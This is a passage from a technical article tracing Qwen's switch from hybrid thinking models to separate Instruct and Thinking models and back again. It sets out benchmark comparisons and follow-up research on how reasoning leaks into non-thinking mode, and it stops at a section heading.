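To explain the losses, the team conjectures that training the model on a broader range of tasks "may compromise its specialized capabilities". It writes that it accepted the losses to make the model more versatile. But in July 2025, Qwen went back to separate models.

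The fusion stage changed several things at once, so the table does not show how much of the drop in scores came from putting two modes into one network. The stage introduced the non-thinking mode, added translation, role-playing and other tasks unrelated to hard mathematics, and replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. Any of these changes could have lowered the AIME score. More than half of the drop on LiveCodeBench came later, during general reinforcement learning, when the network already had both modes.

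To measure how much merging lowered scores, the team would have needed to train a copy of the reasoning model equally broadly, but with thinking examples only. If that copy had also lost about two points on the AIME, the second mode would not have been the cause. The gains are uncertain for the same reason. The higher IF-Eval score may come from instruction-following examples, which a pure reasoning model could also have learned from.

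The non-thinking mode also lacks a comparison with a model trained from the same base only for direct answers. Without thinking, Qwen3-32B scored 28.5 per cent on the AIME after fusion and 31.0 per cent after the final stage, but it is unclear whether such a model would have done better.

A rougher comparison is between Qwen3 and the previous generation's specialized models. In thinking mode, Qwen3-32B beat QwQ-32B, a reasoning model of the same size, on 17 of 23 tests. Without thinking, it beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a chat model more than twice as large, on most of the same tests. Merging the two modes did not prevent Qwen3 from outperforming Qwen's earlier separate models. But Qwen3 had other advantages, including about 36 trillion tokens of pre-training text, nearly double the amount for Qwen2.5, according to TechTalks' *Alibaba’s Qwen3* (2025).

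### One set of weights, two sets of scores

The flagship's scores in its two modes differ enormously on some tests and hardly at all on others.

| Test | Thinking | Non-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 81.5 | 24.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 85.7 | 40.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 70.7 | 35.3 |
| GPQA | 71.1 | 62.9 |
| MMLU-Redux | 92.7 | 89.2 |
| IF-Eval | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 95.6 | 96.1 |
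| RULER (long texts) | 92.2 | 95.0 |

On the 2025 AIME, the model solved on average about 24 of the 30 problems with thinking and 7 without. On IF-Eval and Arena-Hard, thinking used extra tokens but barely improved the scores. On the 2024 AIME, the gap between the two modes of this one network was slightly wider than the gap between DeepSeek's separate fast and reasoning models, V3 and R1.

Besides thinking, the two columns differ in their sampling settings, and on LiveCodeBench the team loosened the instructions in thinking mode so that the model could write more than just the program. These differences are too small to explain a gap of more than 50 points on the AIME, but they could matter where the scores are close.

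Independent measurements of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, agree with Qwen's own. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested it on two years of the AIME and on HMMT, another mathematics competition. It averaged 63.1 per cent with thinking and 19.3 per cent without. Its 2025 AIME scores, 68.6 and 21.4 per cent, are within about a point of Qwen's published figures.

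RULER is the one test in the table where thinking clearly made the results worse. It measures how well a model handles texts of up to about 128,000 tokens, mostly through tasks that require retrieving information from them. The flagship did worse with thinking at every length. The other five models tested, from 4 to 32 billion weights, averaged 1.7 to 5 points lower with thinking. The team suspects that reasoning adds little when the task is only to find something, and that the extra text may get in the way.

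Qwen limited thinking to 8,192 tokens in this test to keep the model from reasoning at excessive length about such long inputs. The model may therefore have given some answers after its thinking was cut off, and the technical report does not give the number of such answers. The lower scores could reflect these cutoffs as well as the thinking itself.

Thinking also failed to help with a practical task outside mathematics. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) had Qwen3 models assign standard diagnosis codes to German descriptions of tumours. Turning thinking on did not raise accuracy and often lowered it, while each answer took more than 100 times as long, between 8 and 37 seconds. Because thinking was so slow, the researchers ran it on only a tenth of their test data, which makes the exact scores less certain than the difference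 in speed. Assigning a code depends on recalling it, and reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model has not learned.

### How the smaller models inherit both modes

Qwen used distillation for its six smaller models instead of repeating the four stages. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", here Qwen3-32B or the flagship.

The teacher first answered requests in both modes, and the team fine-tuned the student on these answers. The student learned some basic reasoning and the meaning of the flags in this way. In the next phase, the student wrote its own replies, in either mode, and the team compared its choices with the teacher's at every token. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training reduces the distance between the student's probabilities and the teacher's, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

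D = Σ p × log(p / q)

One common form of the divergence sums p × log(p/q) over all possible tokens, where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. Suppose a reply so far reads "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.1, and the student gives each 0.5. The divergence is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. It falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

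Distillation gives the model a separate correction at each token, which is much more information to learn from than reinforcement learning provides, because reinforcement learning assigns the same advantage to every token in an attempt, however long the reasoning.

The team compared the two methods on Qwen3-8B, starting from the same partly trained model and using only mathematics and programming problems. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 55.0 to 67.6 per cent and took 17,920 GPU hours (one graphics processor running for one hour is one GPU hour). Distillation raised it to 74.4 per cent in 1,800 GPU hours, about a tenth as many. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports that the company replicated the result, matching reinforcement learning's scores on reasoning tests with a fraction of the computation.

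Qwen's team also argues that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. When the model had 64 attempts at each problem, distillation raised the share it solved at least once from 90.0 to 93.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME and from 83.3 to 86.7 per cent on the 2025 AIME, while reinforcement learning left both shares unchanged. Each year's exam has 30 problems, so these gains amount to one more problem solved per exam, which is weak evidence for the claim.

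The 1,800-hour figure excludes training the teacher, so distillation takes little compute only for a developer that already has a large hybrid model. Qwen had two, and could reuse the results of their four-stage training in six more models. The performance gap between the two modes is as large in the distilled models as in their teachers. Qwen3-4B, for example, scored 73.8 per cent on the 2024 AIME with thinking and 25.0 per cent without.

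Distillation can also blur the two modes if the teacher and student use different ones. Adhinarta and colleagues had a Qwen3-8B teacher think while the student, a copy of the same model, had thinking turned off. The student's average score without thinking rose from 19.3 to as much as 44.6 per cent, but largely because it had begun to reason in its answers. The researchers who worked on tumour codes had the opposite problem, because after they fine-tuned Qwen3 models on their coding questions, the models no longer used the thinking process for those questions even with thinking turned on. A developer who adapts a hybrid model to a new task may therefore have to train and test both modes again, even if the task needs only one.

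## Qwen's return to separate models, and what other developers chose

On 21 July 2025, less than three months after releasing Qwen3, the Qwen team announced on X that it would stop using hybrid thinking and instead train Instruct models, which answer directly, separately from Thinking models, which always reason first. The aim was to "get the best quality possible", according to the post as quoted by VentureBeat (2025). In its documentation, Qwen credits the change to community requests and "insights from further research", but does not describe the research.

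VentureBeat adds that the hybrid design left users to decide when the model should think, and that the model sometimes behaved inconsistently. With separate models, users still have to choose which one to use, so the argument for the split depends on quality.

### Six models in place of three

Qwen released the 235-billion-weight Instruct model on the day of the announcement and the Thinking version on 25 July. A 30-billion-weight pair followed on 29 and 30 July, according to Willison's *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507* (2025). Willison called the split a reversal of the April design. Qwen also released a 4-billion-weight pair. The hosting company Featherless dates a copy of the Thinking version to 6 August (*Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507*, 2025). All six names end in 2507, for July 2025. Qwen's other five sizes stayed hybrid.

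The Instruct models never write a thinking block, not even the empty one that Qwen3 used in non-thinking mode. The Thinking models always start by reasoning because the chat template, which turns a conversation into the single text that the model continues, opens the block automatically. Neither kind needs the enable_thinking setting.

VentureBeat reported that Qwen also released task-specific models that week, a 480-billion-parameter model for programming and a translation model covering more than 92 languages.

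### How the new models scored

Each new model came with a model card, a page where the developer describes the model and lists its test results. The table uses Qwen's published scores to compare the two 235B models, Instruct and Thinking, with the matching modes of the April model. The LiveCodeBench problems date from February to May 2025, and the April model scored lower on them than on the older set in the technical report. Arena-Hard v2 is a newer version of the test of open-ended requests, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

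| Test | April, non-thinking | Instruct-2507 | April, thinking | Thinking-2507 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 89.2 | 93.1 | 92.7 | 93.8 |
| GPQA | 62.9 | 77.5 | 71.1 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 24.7 | 70.3 | 81.5 | 92.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 32.9 | 51.8 | 55.7 | 74.1 |
| IF-Eval | 83.2 | 88.7 | 83.4 | 87.8 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 52.0 | 79.2 | 61.5 | 79.7 |

The Thinking model improved on all 25 tests on its model card, and the Instruct model improved on 27 of 28. The Instruct model's score fell only on Aider-Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, from 59.6 to 57.3. The largest gain was on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, where the score without thinking rose from 37.7 to 95.0. The next largest gains were in competition mathematics, also without thinking. On the 2025 AIME, the gap between scores with and without thinking shrank from 57 points to 22.

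The smaller models followed a similar pattern. The next table, drawn from two Qwen model cards, shows the 30B model without thinking and the 4B model with thinking.

| Test | 30B April, non-thinking | 30B Instruct-2507 | 4B April, thinking | 4B Thinking-2507 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 84.1 | 89.3 | 83.7 | 86.1 |
| GPQA | 54.8 | 70.4 | 55.9 | 65.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.6 | 61.3 | 65.6 | 81.3 |
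| LiveCodeBench | 29.0 | 43.2 | 48.4 | 55.2 |
| IF-Eval | 83.7 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 87.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 24.8 | 69.0 | 13.7 | 34.9 |

The 30B Instruct model did worse than its predecessor on two of 25 tests. One measures how well a model follows instructions in multi-turn, multilingual conversations, and the other simulates technical support for telephone customers.

The other two models also improved on MMLU-Redux. The 30B Thinking model rose from 89.5 to 91.4, according to the hosting company FriendliAI's copy of its model card, *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*. The 4B Instruct model rose from 77.3 to 84.2, according to two of Qwen's model cards.

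On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, non-thinking scores rose by 7.8, 9.3 and 11.6 points for the 235B, 30B and 4B models, while thinking scores rose by only 1.6, 2.4 and 3.6 points. This would be consistent with a shared network having mainly hurt the non-thinking mode, but the thinking scores also started higher and had less room to rise.

### Why this was not a controlled test

Besides separating the modes, Qwen says it spent the three months between the April and July models scaling up the model's reasoning, and that the new version thinks for longer. More training and longer thinking would likely improve a model's performance in mathematics whether or not it also had a non-thinking mode.

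Qwen also allowed the new Thinking models up to 81,920 tokens of output on the hardest tests. The April scores on the AIME, GPQA, MMLU-Redux and IF-Eval are identical to those in the technical report, so Qwen probably copied them rather than rerunning the old model under the new limits. Longer thinking also costs more. At the API price of $8.40 per million output tokens that VentureBeat gives, a reply that used all 81,920 tokens would cost about 69 cents.

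Some of the improvements have no obvious connection with the two modes. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the 235B model's non-thinking score rose from 12.2 to 54.3. Separating the modes is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts, and Qwen lists better coverage of rare knowledge among the changes. On a version of RULER with texts of up to a million tokens, the 30B model's average non-thinking score rose from 72.0 to 86.8, with the largest gains on long inputs. Extra training on long texts probably explains this.

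The 4B Thinking model scored 81.3 on the 2025 AIME, up from 65.6 for the 4B hybrid and almost the same as the April flagship in thinking mode, which has nearly 60 times as many weights. Removing the non-thinking mode might account for some of the roughly 16-point gain, but fusion and the stage after it together lowered Qwen3-32B's score on the 2024 AIME by only 2.4 points.

The Instruct models' mathematics scores are also hard to interpret because the models can work through a problem in the answer, even though they write no thinking block. Qwen recommends allowing 16,384 tokens for the output and, when testing the model on mathematics, telling it to "reason step by step". Given the equation, Instruct-2507 could find all four roots and test each one in its visible answer. Part of the jump from 24.7 to 70.3 may come from longer answers, but Qwen's model cards don't give answer lengths.

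Researchers outside Qwen have since run smaller, controlled comparisons of hybrid and separate training.

One set of results does fit the idea that the April modes interfered with each other. In five tests, the model acts as a customer-service agent, talking to a simulated customer and using tools to change bookings or orders. The April flagship did worse with thinking than without it on all five. On one of them, a set of retail tasks, it scored 40.4 with thinking and 64.9 without. In July, the Thinking model scored 71.9 on those tasks and the Instruct model 74.6, but the Thinking model did better on three of the other four tests. Thinking evidently no longer hurt performance on this kind of work, but Qwen had also improved the models' tool use in the meantime, and better tool-use training could have had the same effect within a hybrid.

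### What went wrong, according to a member of the team

After leaving the Qwen team, Junyang Lin gave a fuller explanation in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*. He writes that at the beginning of 2025, many on the team wanted a single system with adjustable effort that could eventually determine how much reasoning a request needed. He still thinks this was the right idea, but the training data made it difficult.

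The two modes call for different behaviour. Customers who use an Instruct model for rewriting, labelling or extracting data want short, fast answers in an exact format. A Thinking model is rewarded for spending more tokens on hard problems and exploring alternatives. According to Lin, training on a poorly chosen mixture of the two makes the thinking bloated and indecisive, and the direct answers less reliable and more expensive. He admits that the team "did not get everything right" when it tried to merge the modes and improve its data at the same time.

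Lin says that many customers wanted cheap, high-volume processing, and that merging had no obvious benefit for them. A company sorting a million customer messages into ten categories, for example, has no use for thinking, because it needs only one word per message and even two sentences of deliberation before each answer would multiply its bill. With thinking turned off, a hybrid costs no more per token than a separate model of the same size, so these customers gain from separate models only if the Instruct model is more accurate or more concise.

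Lin's account is informative because he took part in the work, but he wrote it afterwards and gives no measurements. It suggests the split was a practical decision about how to organise training. If the problem lay in the data, better data could in principle fix it without a second set of weights. Lin says that separate models let the team solve each mode's problems "more cleanly", which is a weaker claim than that one network cannot do both jobs well.

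He also argues that a successfully merged model can work at many levels of effort and ideally chooses between them. A model that merely contains both modes can still behave like "two awkwardly stitched personalities". The April Qwen3 fell short of his standard in one respect, because it had learned only two modes, although its budget could interrupt the thinking at any point.

### Other developers kept one network

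On 28 July, a week after Qwen's announcement, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-4.5, a hybrid with 355 billion weights, and a smaller version with 106 billion. A week is far too short to train such a model, so Z.ai can't have built it in response to Qwen. In August, DeepSeek made the opposite change to Qwen's, replacing its separate fast and reasoning models with DeepSeek-V3.1, a hybrid with what it called "Think & Non-Think" modes.

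In both GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, the chat template selects the mode, much as it did with Qwen3's enable_thinking setting.

Lin reports that Z.ai presented GLM-4.5 as a way to unify reasoning, programming and agent work. Agent work gives a practical reason to use one network, since some steps need much more thought than others. As a model reads the conversation, it stores intermediate results so that it does not have to process the same text again. One network can keep using those results, but a system that switches between separate models has to reprocess the conversation because a model with different weights cannot use them.

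OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, released on 5 August, always reason, and the developer sets the level of effort in the system prompt. This makes them reasoning models with effort levels, like o3-mini, rather than hybrids. Controlling effort this way also depends more on training than control through a chat template does, because the models have to learn how long to reason at each level.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lets developers cap its thinking with a token budget, or turn thinking off by setting the budget to zero. With Gemini 3, Google moved to named levels, much as Anthropic replaced Claude's token budget with an effort setting.

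### How good can a hybrid be without thinking?

Qwen's model cards also list scores for other companies' hybrids, which help check the claim that the split produced the better non-thinking scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking off scored 61.6 on the 2025 AIME, compared with 61.3 for the new 30B Instruct model and 21.6 for the April 30B hybrid. Gemini also beat the Instruct model on GPQA, 78.3 to 70.4, but scored lower on LiveCodeBench and Arena-Hard v2.

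A hybrid can therefore be strong at mathematics in non-thinking mode. Google has not published the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which may be much larger than Qwen's model, so the comparison does not rule out that merging reduces performance. But it is now harder to attribute the April model's weak results to merging alone.

Other hybrids scored much lower on the same exam without thinking. Claude Opus 4 scored 33.9 and the April 235B Qwen3 scored 24.7, about half of Gemini's score or less. Different developers trained these models in different ways, and some models may write more of their working in the answer than others. Whatever the cause of the gap, having two modes in one network does not determine the non-thinking score.

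### Qwen merges the modes again

Qwen returned to a single network with Qwen3.5. It released the 397-billion-weight flagship on 16 February 2026, three medium-sized models on 24 February, and four small ones, of 0.8 to 9 billion weights, on 2 March (Qwen, 2026). The flagship had been split into two models for almost seven months.

The flagship thinks by default, and developers can turn thinking off with the same enable_thinking setting that the April 2025 models used. Qwen recommends different sampling settings for the two modes on the model card. Qwen no longer officially supports the "/think" and "/no_think" flags, so users cannot rely on typing them into a message to switch modes.

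The card also describes Qwen3.5 as having an "Efficient Hybrid Architecture". "Hybrid" here means that the network combines two ways of processing earlier text. A model could have this architecture and still have only one thinking mode. In its list of improvements, Qwen covers images, efficiency, reinforcement learning, languages and training infrastructure, but does not explain why it reunited the modes.

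In thinking mode, the merged flagship, Qwen3.5, outperformed the specialised 235B Thinking-2507 that came before it, scoring 88.4 against 81.1 on GPQA, 92.6 against 87.8 on IF-Eval, and 83.6 against 74.1 on LiveCodeBench. Qwen3.5 was also larger and newer, with a different architecture, so these gains are no stronger evidence for merging than the July 2025 gains were against it. They do show that Qwen could return to one network without losing the progress it had made with separate models.

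The flagship's model card gives only one score for each test. Qwen published scores in both modes for one of the small models, Qwen3.5-2B, alongside scores for the separate 4B models from 2025 and an older 1.7B hybrid.

| Test and mode | Qwen3-1.7B, hybrid | Qwen3-4B-2507, separate models | Qwen3.5-2B, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, non-thinking | 40.2 | 69.6 | 55.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, thinking | 56.5 | 74.0 | 66.5 |
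| MMLU-Redux, non-thinking | 64.4 | 84.2 | 69.2 |
| MMLU-Redux, thinking | 73.9 | 86.1 | 79.6 |
| IF-Eval, non-thinking | 68.2 | 83.4 | 61.2 |
| IF-Eval, thinking | 72.5 | 87.4 | 78.6 |

The separate models are twice as large as Qwen3.5-2B, so their higher scores are expected. The gaps between the thinking and non-thinking modes are more informative. On IF-Eval, thinking added about 4 points for the older hybrid and for the separate pair, but 17 for Qwen3.5-2B. Without thinking, Qwen3.5-2B was stronger on knowledge than the slightly smaller hybrid from April 2025, but worse at following format instructions. Lin describes this kind of weakness, and it would matter to the company sorting customer messages. But the older model was also a hybrid, so merging alone cannot explain the decline.

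Very small hybrids may have trouble with thinking too. The 0.8B version of Qwen3.5 scored 52.1 on IF-Eval without thinking and 44.0 with it. Its GPQA score with thinking was 11.9, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing randomly among four options. It must often have failed to give a usable answer, perhaps because it ran out of tokens while still reasoning. Qwen says the 2B model is meant for prototyping, fine-tuning and research, so results from models this small are weak evidence about the flagship.

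Qwen seems to have kept the merged design in its next generation. An automated support-forum answer in *Warning while serving Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-FP8* gives the same setting for turning off thinking in Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6. This is weak evidence, but the official model cards point the same way. *Qwen3 4B 2507 Instruct*, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, marks the separate 4B Instruct model as deprecated and suggests Qwen3.5 4B instead.

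This outcome is consistent with Lin's explanation. If Qwen separated the modes to fix the data for each one, it could merge them again once the data was better. Qwen has not confirmed that this happened, and it may have had other reasons for merging them, such as the cost of training and maintaining two models at every size.

The table lists the designs in order of release. The entries for GLM, DeepSeek, gpt-oss and Gemini describe models from 2025, and a developer's later models may work differently.

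| Model | Release | How the developer controls thinking | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | First half of 2025 | Token budget, which can be zero | Hybrid |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | Setting, flags in messages, token budget | Hybrid |
| Qwen3-2507 | July and August 2025 | Choice between two models | Split |
| GLM-4.5 | 28 July 2025 | Chat template | Hybrid |
| gpt-oss | 5 August 2025 | Effort level in the system prompt | Thinking-only |
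| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | Chat template | Hybrid |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Effort level | Thinking-only |
| Qwen3.5 | February and March 2026 | Setting | Hybrid |
| Qwen3.6 | 2026 | Setting | Apparently hybrid |

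## Experiments on keeping two modes apart in one network

Qwen changed too much between its April and July models for a comparison to show whether merging the modes had limited the April hybrids' performance. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, first released in October 2025, describes a more controlled test. Its researchers, most of them at Case Western Reserve University, trained a thinking-only model, a non-thinking-only model and a hybrid from the same starting weights.

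### A hybrid against two single-mode models

Each model trained on 80,000 examples from the same collection of math problems. The thinking-only model trained on long solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1, and the non-thinking-only model on short solutions without a thinking passage. The hybrid trained on both kinds, with five thinking examples for every four non-thinking ones. According to the experiment's description, all three started from the base model Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion weights.

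The table shows the results on MATH 500. Reflection words are terms such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which usually mean that a model is checking or changing its reasoning. The counts cover all of a model's answers.

| Model and mode | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per answer | Reflection words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking-only model | 86.7 | 4,341 | 99,149 |
| Hybrid, thinking | 86.1 | 4,539 | 105,655 |
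| Non-thinking-only model | 53.1 | 430 | 0 |
| Hybrid, non-thinking | 77.4 | 2,971 | 64,622 |

Learning a second mode made the hybrid only slightly worse in thinking mode. On the 2024 AIME it scored 29.3 per cent, compared with 33.3 for the thinking-only model. That is 12 fewer correct answers out of 300, if each model attempted the 30 problems ten times, as the group's published averages imply. The hybrid also trained on only about 44,000 thinking examples, compared with 80,000 for the thinking-only model. Qwen's technical report had no such comparison. This experiment suggests that adding a second mode need not make thinking mode much worse, although it was far smaller than Qwen's training and used no reinforcement learning.

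In non-thinking mode, the hybrid wrote seven times as many tokens as the model trained only for direct answers and scored 24 points higher. It used about 13 reflection words per answer, compared with 21 in thinking mode. Turning thinking off shortened its output by about a third, but mode leakage was severe, with much of the reasoning moving into the answer.

Sharing weights may not be the only cause, because the hybrid also had less training on short answers. It had about 36,000 direct examples, fewer than half as many as the non-thinking-only model. The AIME results for non-thinking mode are too inconsistent to help settle the question. The main table lists 5 per cent and 854 tokens for the hybrid, the same figures the appendix gives for a different model. Another appendix table, which otherwise matches the hybrid's results, lists 23.3 per cent and 5,744 tokens.

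Released hybrids leak much less than this one. On MATH 500, Qwen3-8B used 646 reflection words in non-thinking mode, or about one for every eight answers, and 83,703 in thinking mode. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with no thinking mode, used none. Qwen2.5 wrote 703 tokens per answer and Qwen3 wrote 958. But the two models belong to different generations, with different training texts and methods, so this comparison cannot show that the second mode caused the extra length.

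### Four training choices that affect leakage

The researchers then varied the training of hybrids that started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found four changes that shortened the direct answers. The table shows one example of each, again on MATH 500 in non-thinking mode.

| Change | Number of examples | Tokens per answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training data | 20,000 to 140,000 | 2,214 to 776 | 60.1 to 63.9 |
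| Different questions for the two modes, instead of two answers to each question | 40,000 | 1,438 to 943 | 62.1 to 61.8 |
| Two direct examples per thinking example, instead of roughly one | 80,000 | 1,086 to 761 | 63.2 to 66.8 |
| Thinking examples first and a mixture afterwards, instead of a mixture throughout | 20,000 | 2,214 to 870 | 60.1 to 47.3 |

Training on more data shortened answers without lowering accuracy, but mainly in mathematics, the subject of all the training examples. On the science questions of GPQA, the hybrid still wrote 4,583 tokens per direct answer after training on 140,000 examples, compared with 977 for the chat model it started from.

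The other three changes had drawbacks or worked less reliably. Using different questions for the two modes made little difference when the researchers repeated the test with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Adding direct examples left less training for thinking mode, and its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 27.7 per cent with roughly equal proportions to 20.6 per cent with four direct examples for each thinking one.

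Training in two phases, as Qwen did with Qwen3, shortened direct answers considerably, but with 40,000 examples it also reduced their accuracy by almost 19 points. With 140,000 examples, this drop disappeared. The researchers suspect that when the two kinds of examples are mixed, the long thinking examples dominate the weight updates and the model learns too little from the short ones. In the second of two phases, the model can already reason and only has to learn when to do so. They call this interpretation plausible but have not tested it.

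Their final recipe combines two-phase training with 140,000 examples. Compared with training on an ordinary mixture of 80,000 examples, it cut direct answers on MATH 500 from 1,086 tokens to 586 and reflection words from 5,917 to 522, with almost the same accuracy. The larger dataset alone cut the length to 776 tokens, so it accounts for about 310 of the 500 tokens saved, and two-phase training accounts for the other 190.

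Even with this recipe, the hybrid was less accurate without thinking than the model it was made from. It scored 63.6 per cent on MATH 500, compared with about 75 per cent for the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### Separate weights inside one network

Better training data reduced leakage but did not eliminate it, so largely the same group changed the network itself. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave each mode some weights of its own.

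Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention lets the model use information from earlier tokens when it processes the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the result for each token separately. Path-Lock Expert gives every layer two MLPs that start as identical copies, one used only in thinking mode and the other only in non-thinking mode. The last "/think" or "/no_think" flag in the input determines which MLP every layer uses for the whole answer. The user chooses the mode, whereas a router would choose it by estimating the difficulty of the question.

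The two modes share everything else, including attention, the numerical representations of tokens, and the final step that assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training on a thinking example updates the thinking MLPs and the shared parts, but not the non-thinking MLPs.

Wang and colleagues built one version of Path-Lock Expert from Qwen's separate 4B Instruct model of July 2025. For comparison, they trained an ordinary hybrid from the same model with their earlier two-phase method. Without thinking, Path-Lock Expert scored 44.7 per cent on the 2024 AIME, and the ordinary hybrid scored 35.3 per cent. Path-Lock Expert's answers were less than half as long, at 4,101 tokens against 8,665, and contained 0.35 reflection words each, compared with 6.01 for the ordinary hybrid. With thinking, the two models scored about the same, at 61.3 and 60.0 per cent.

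On easier or less mathematical tests, the benefit was mostly shorter answers. With thinking turned off, both models scored about 46 per cent on GPQA, but Path-Lock Expert used 736 tokens per answer and the ordinary hybrid used 2,514.

The gains look larger on Qwen2.5-7B, where non-thinking accuracy on the AIME rose from 3.3 to 26.0 per cent. But several of the comparison model's scores are identical to those in the group's earlier paper and seem to come from that paper's training run, so the two models may not have been trained on the same data.

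The researchers also compared Path-Lock Expert with two single-mode models, using the same 4-billion-weight base model and matched data.

| Test and mode | Single-mode model (%) | Path-Lock Expert (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH 500, thinking | 80.5 | 82.4 |
| MATH 500, non-thinking | 64.3 | 64.5 |
| AIME 2024, thinking | 22.0 | 21.3 |
| AIME 2024, non-thinking | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| GPQA, thinking | 30.3 | 34.0 |
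| GPQA, non-thinking | 31.0 | 34.0 |

Its direct answers on MATH 500 were also about as short as the specialist's, at 368 tokens against 358. One network of this kind can therefore replace two separately trained models, at least at this size. The test did not include an ordinary hybrid trained from the same base on the same data, so it does not show that the extra MLPs were necessary.

Some leakage remained, and it was greater when the starting model had already learned to reason at length. Wang and colleagues suspect that the shared attention preserves this behavior.

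Whether Path-Lock Expert is still one model is debatable. MLPs hold about two-thirds of the weights in these networks, and each mode has its own MLPs, so the network takes up about 1.67 times as much storage as an ordinary model, while two separate models take up twice as much. Each answer uses as many weights as an ordinary model would, but about two-thirds of them belong to a single mode. Judged by their weights, the two modes are mostly separate models. But the developer trains and stores one network, and training in either mode still affects the other through the shared weights.

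The design also seems to lose a practical advantage of using one network. The selected MLPs process the whole conversation, so switching modes between turns would probably require processing the earlier text again, as switching between separate models does.

### How reinforcement learning weakens the off switch

The experiments so far relied on supervised fine-tuning. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three hybrid Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning with thinking turned off. They used mathematics problems and rewarded only correct final answers.

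The 8B model's non-thinking accuracy rose from 17 to 43 per cent on 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. Its answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and the number of reflection words per answer rose from 1.3 to 13. The original model already scored 74 per cent in thinking mode. The training might have taught the model new ways to solve problems, or brought existing reasoning from thinking mode into non-thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart by intervening in three parts of the network.

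They started with the weights. If training changes the weights from W to W + ΔW, then multiplying ΔW by a number c exaggerates whatever the model has learned:

W_new = W + c × ΔW

With c = 3, the model scored 72 per cent without thinking, close to the original's score with thinking. No value of c took it above 74. The exaggerated models also began to write the marker that closes a thinking block, although the software had already closed the empty block before the answer. At c = 3, the marker appeared in 51 per cent of answers, whereas the original model never wrote it in 1,260 non-thinking answers. It typically came 91 per cent of the way through the text, compared with 92 per cent in real thinking mode, so the models seemed to be finishing a thinking passage that they had never formally opened.

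Zhu and colleagues call this test exploratory. They chose the values of c on the same 90 problems they used to measure accuracy, and high values pushed the model far outside its training conditions. At c = 5, only about a third of its answers ended within the 32,768-token limit.

The next intervention involved activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The researchers had the original model process the same texts in both modes and found eight directions per layer that captured much of the difference. They then let the trained model answer questions while the original model processed the same tokens alongside it. At almost every layer, they replaced the trained model's activations along those eight directions with the original's:

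h_new = h_trained + QQᵀ(h_original − h_trained)

Here h stands for the activations, and the matrix QQᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the eight directions. The rest of the trained model's activations stay the same.

This replacement lowered the trained model's accuracy from 41.1 to 24.4 per cent. The original model scored 18.9 per cent in this experiment, so the replacement removed 75 per cent of the gain from training. Replacing the values along the eight directions in which activations vary most in general removed 22 per cent of the gain, and doing so along eight random directions had no clear effect. Giving the original model the trained model's values along the eight thinking-related directions raised its accuracy to 30 per cent, which is half of the gain.

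The last intervention concerned attention heads, the units within each layer that draw information from particular earlier tokens. Qwen3's non-thinking prompt differs from its thinking prompt only by an empty thinking block of four tokens. The researchers blocked attention to those tokens in the 5 per cent of heads that relied on them most, and the original 8B model's activations moved 78 per cent of the way to thinking mode. Blocking the same number of random heads moved them 3 per cent. The empty block therefore turns thinking off in large part through the heads that attend to it most.

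Reinforcement learning worked through some of the same heads. Copying the output of one of them from the trained 8B model into the original model reproduced 44 per cent of the shift towards thinking mode. This test measured activations on fixed texts, so it does not show how much that head contributed to accuracy.

The reward may explain why the training had this effect. It did not score reasoning directly, but among several attempts at the same question, the correct ones resembled thinking-mode text slightly more than the wrong ones, so making correct attempts more likely also favoured that style. A single update based on these rewards moved the model's activations slightly towards thinking mode. When the researchers shuffled the rewards within each group of attempts, the update moved the activations slightly away from it.

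The interventions are strong evidence that much of the gain came from leakage, at least in the 8B model on competition mathematics. But replacing the activations left a quarter of the gain intact, and training also moved the activations about as far in directions unrelated to the difference between the modes. The percentages are also rough, because the model answered each of the 90 problems only twice. Still, when a developer reports better non-thinking scores after reinforcement learning, part of the improvement may come from the non-thinking setting suppressing thinking less effectively.

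### A fault or useful reasoning?

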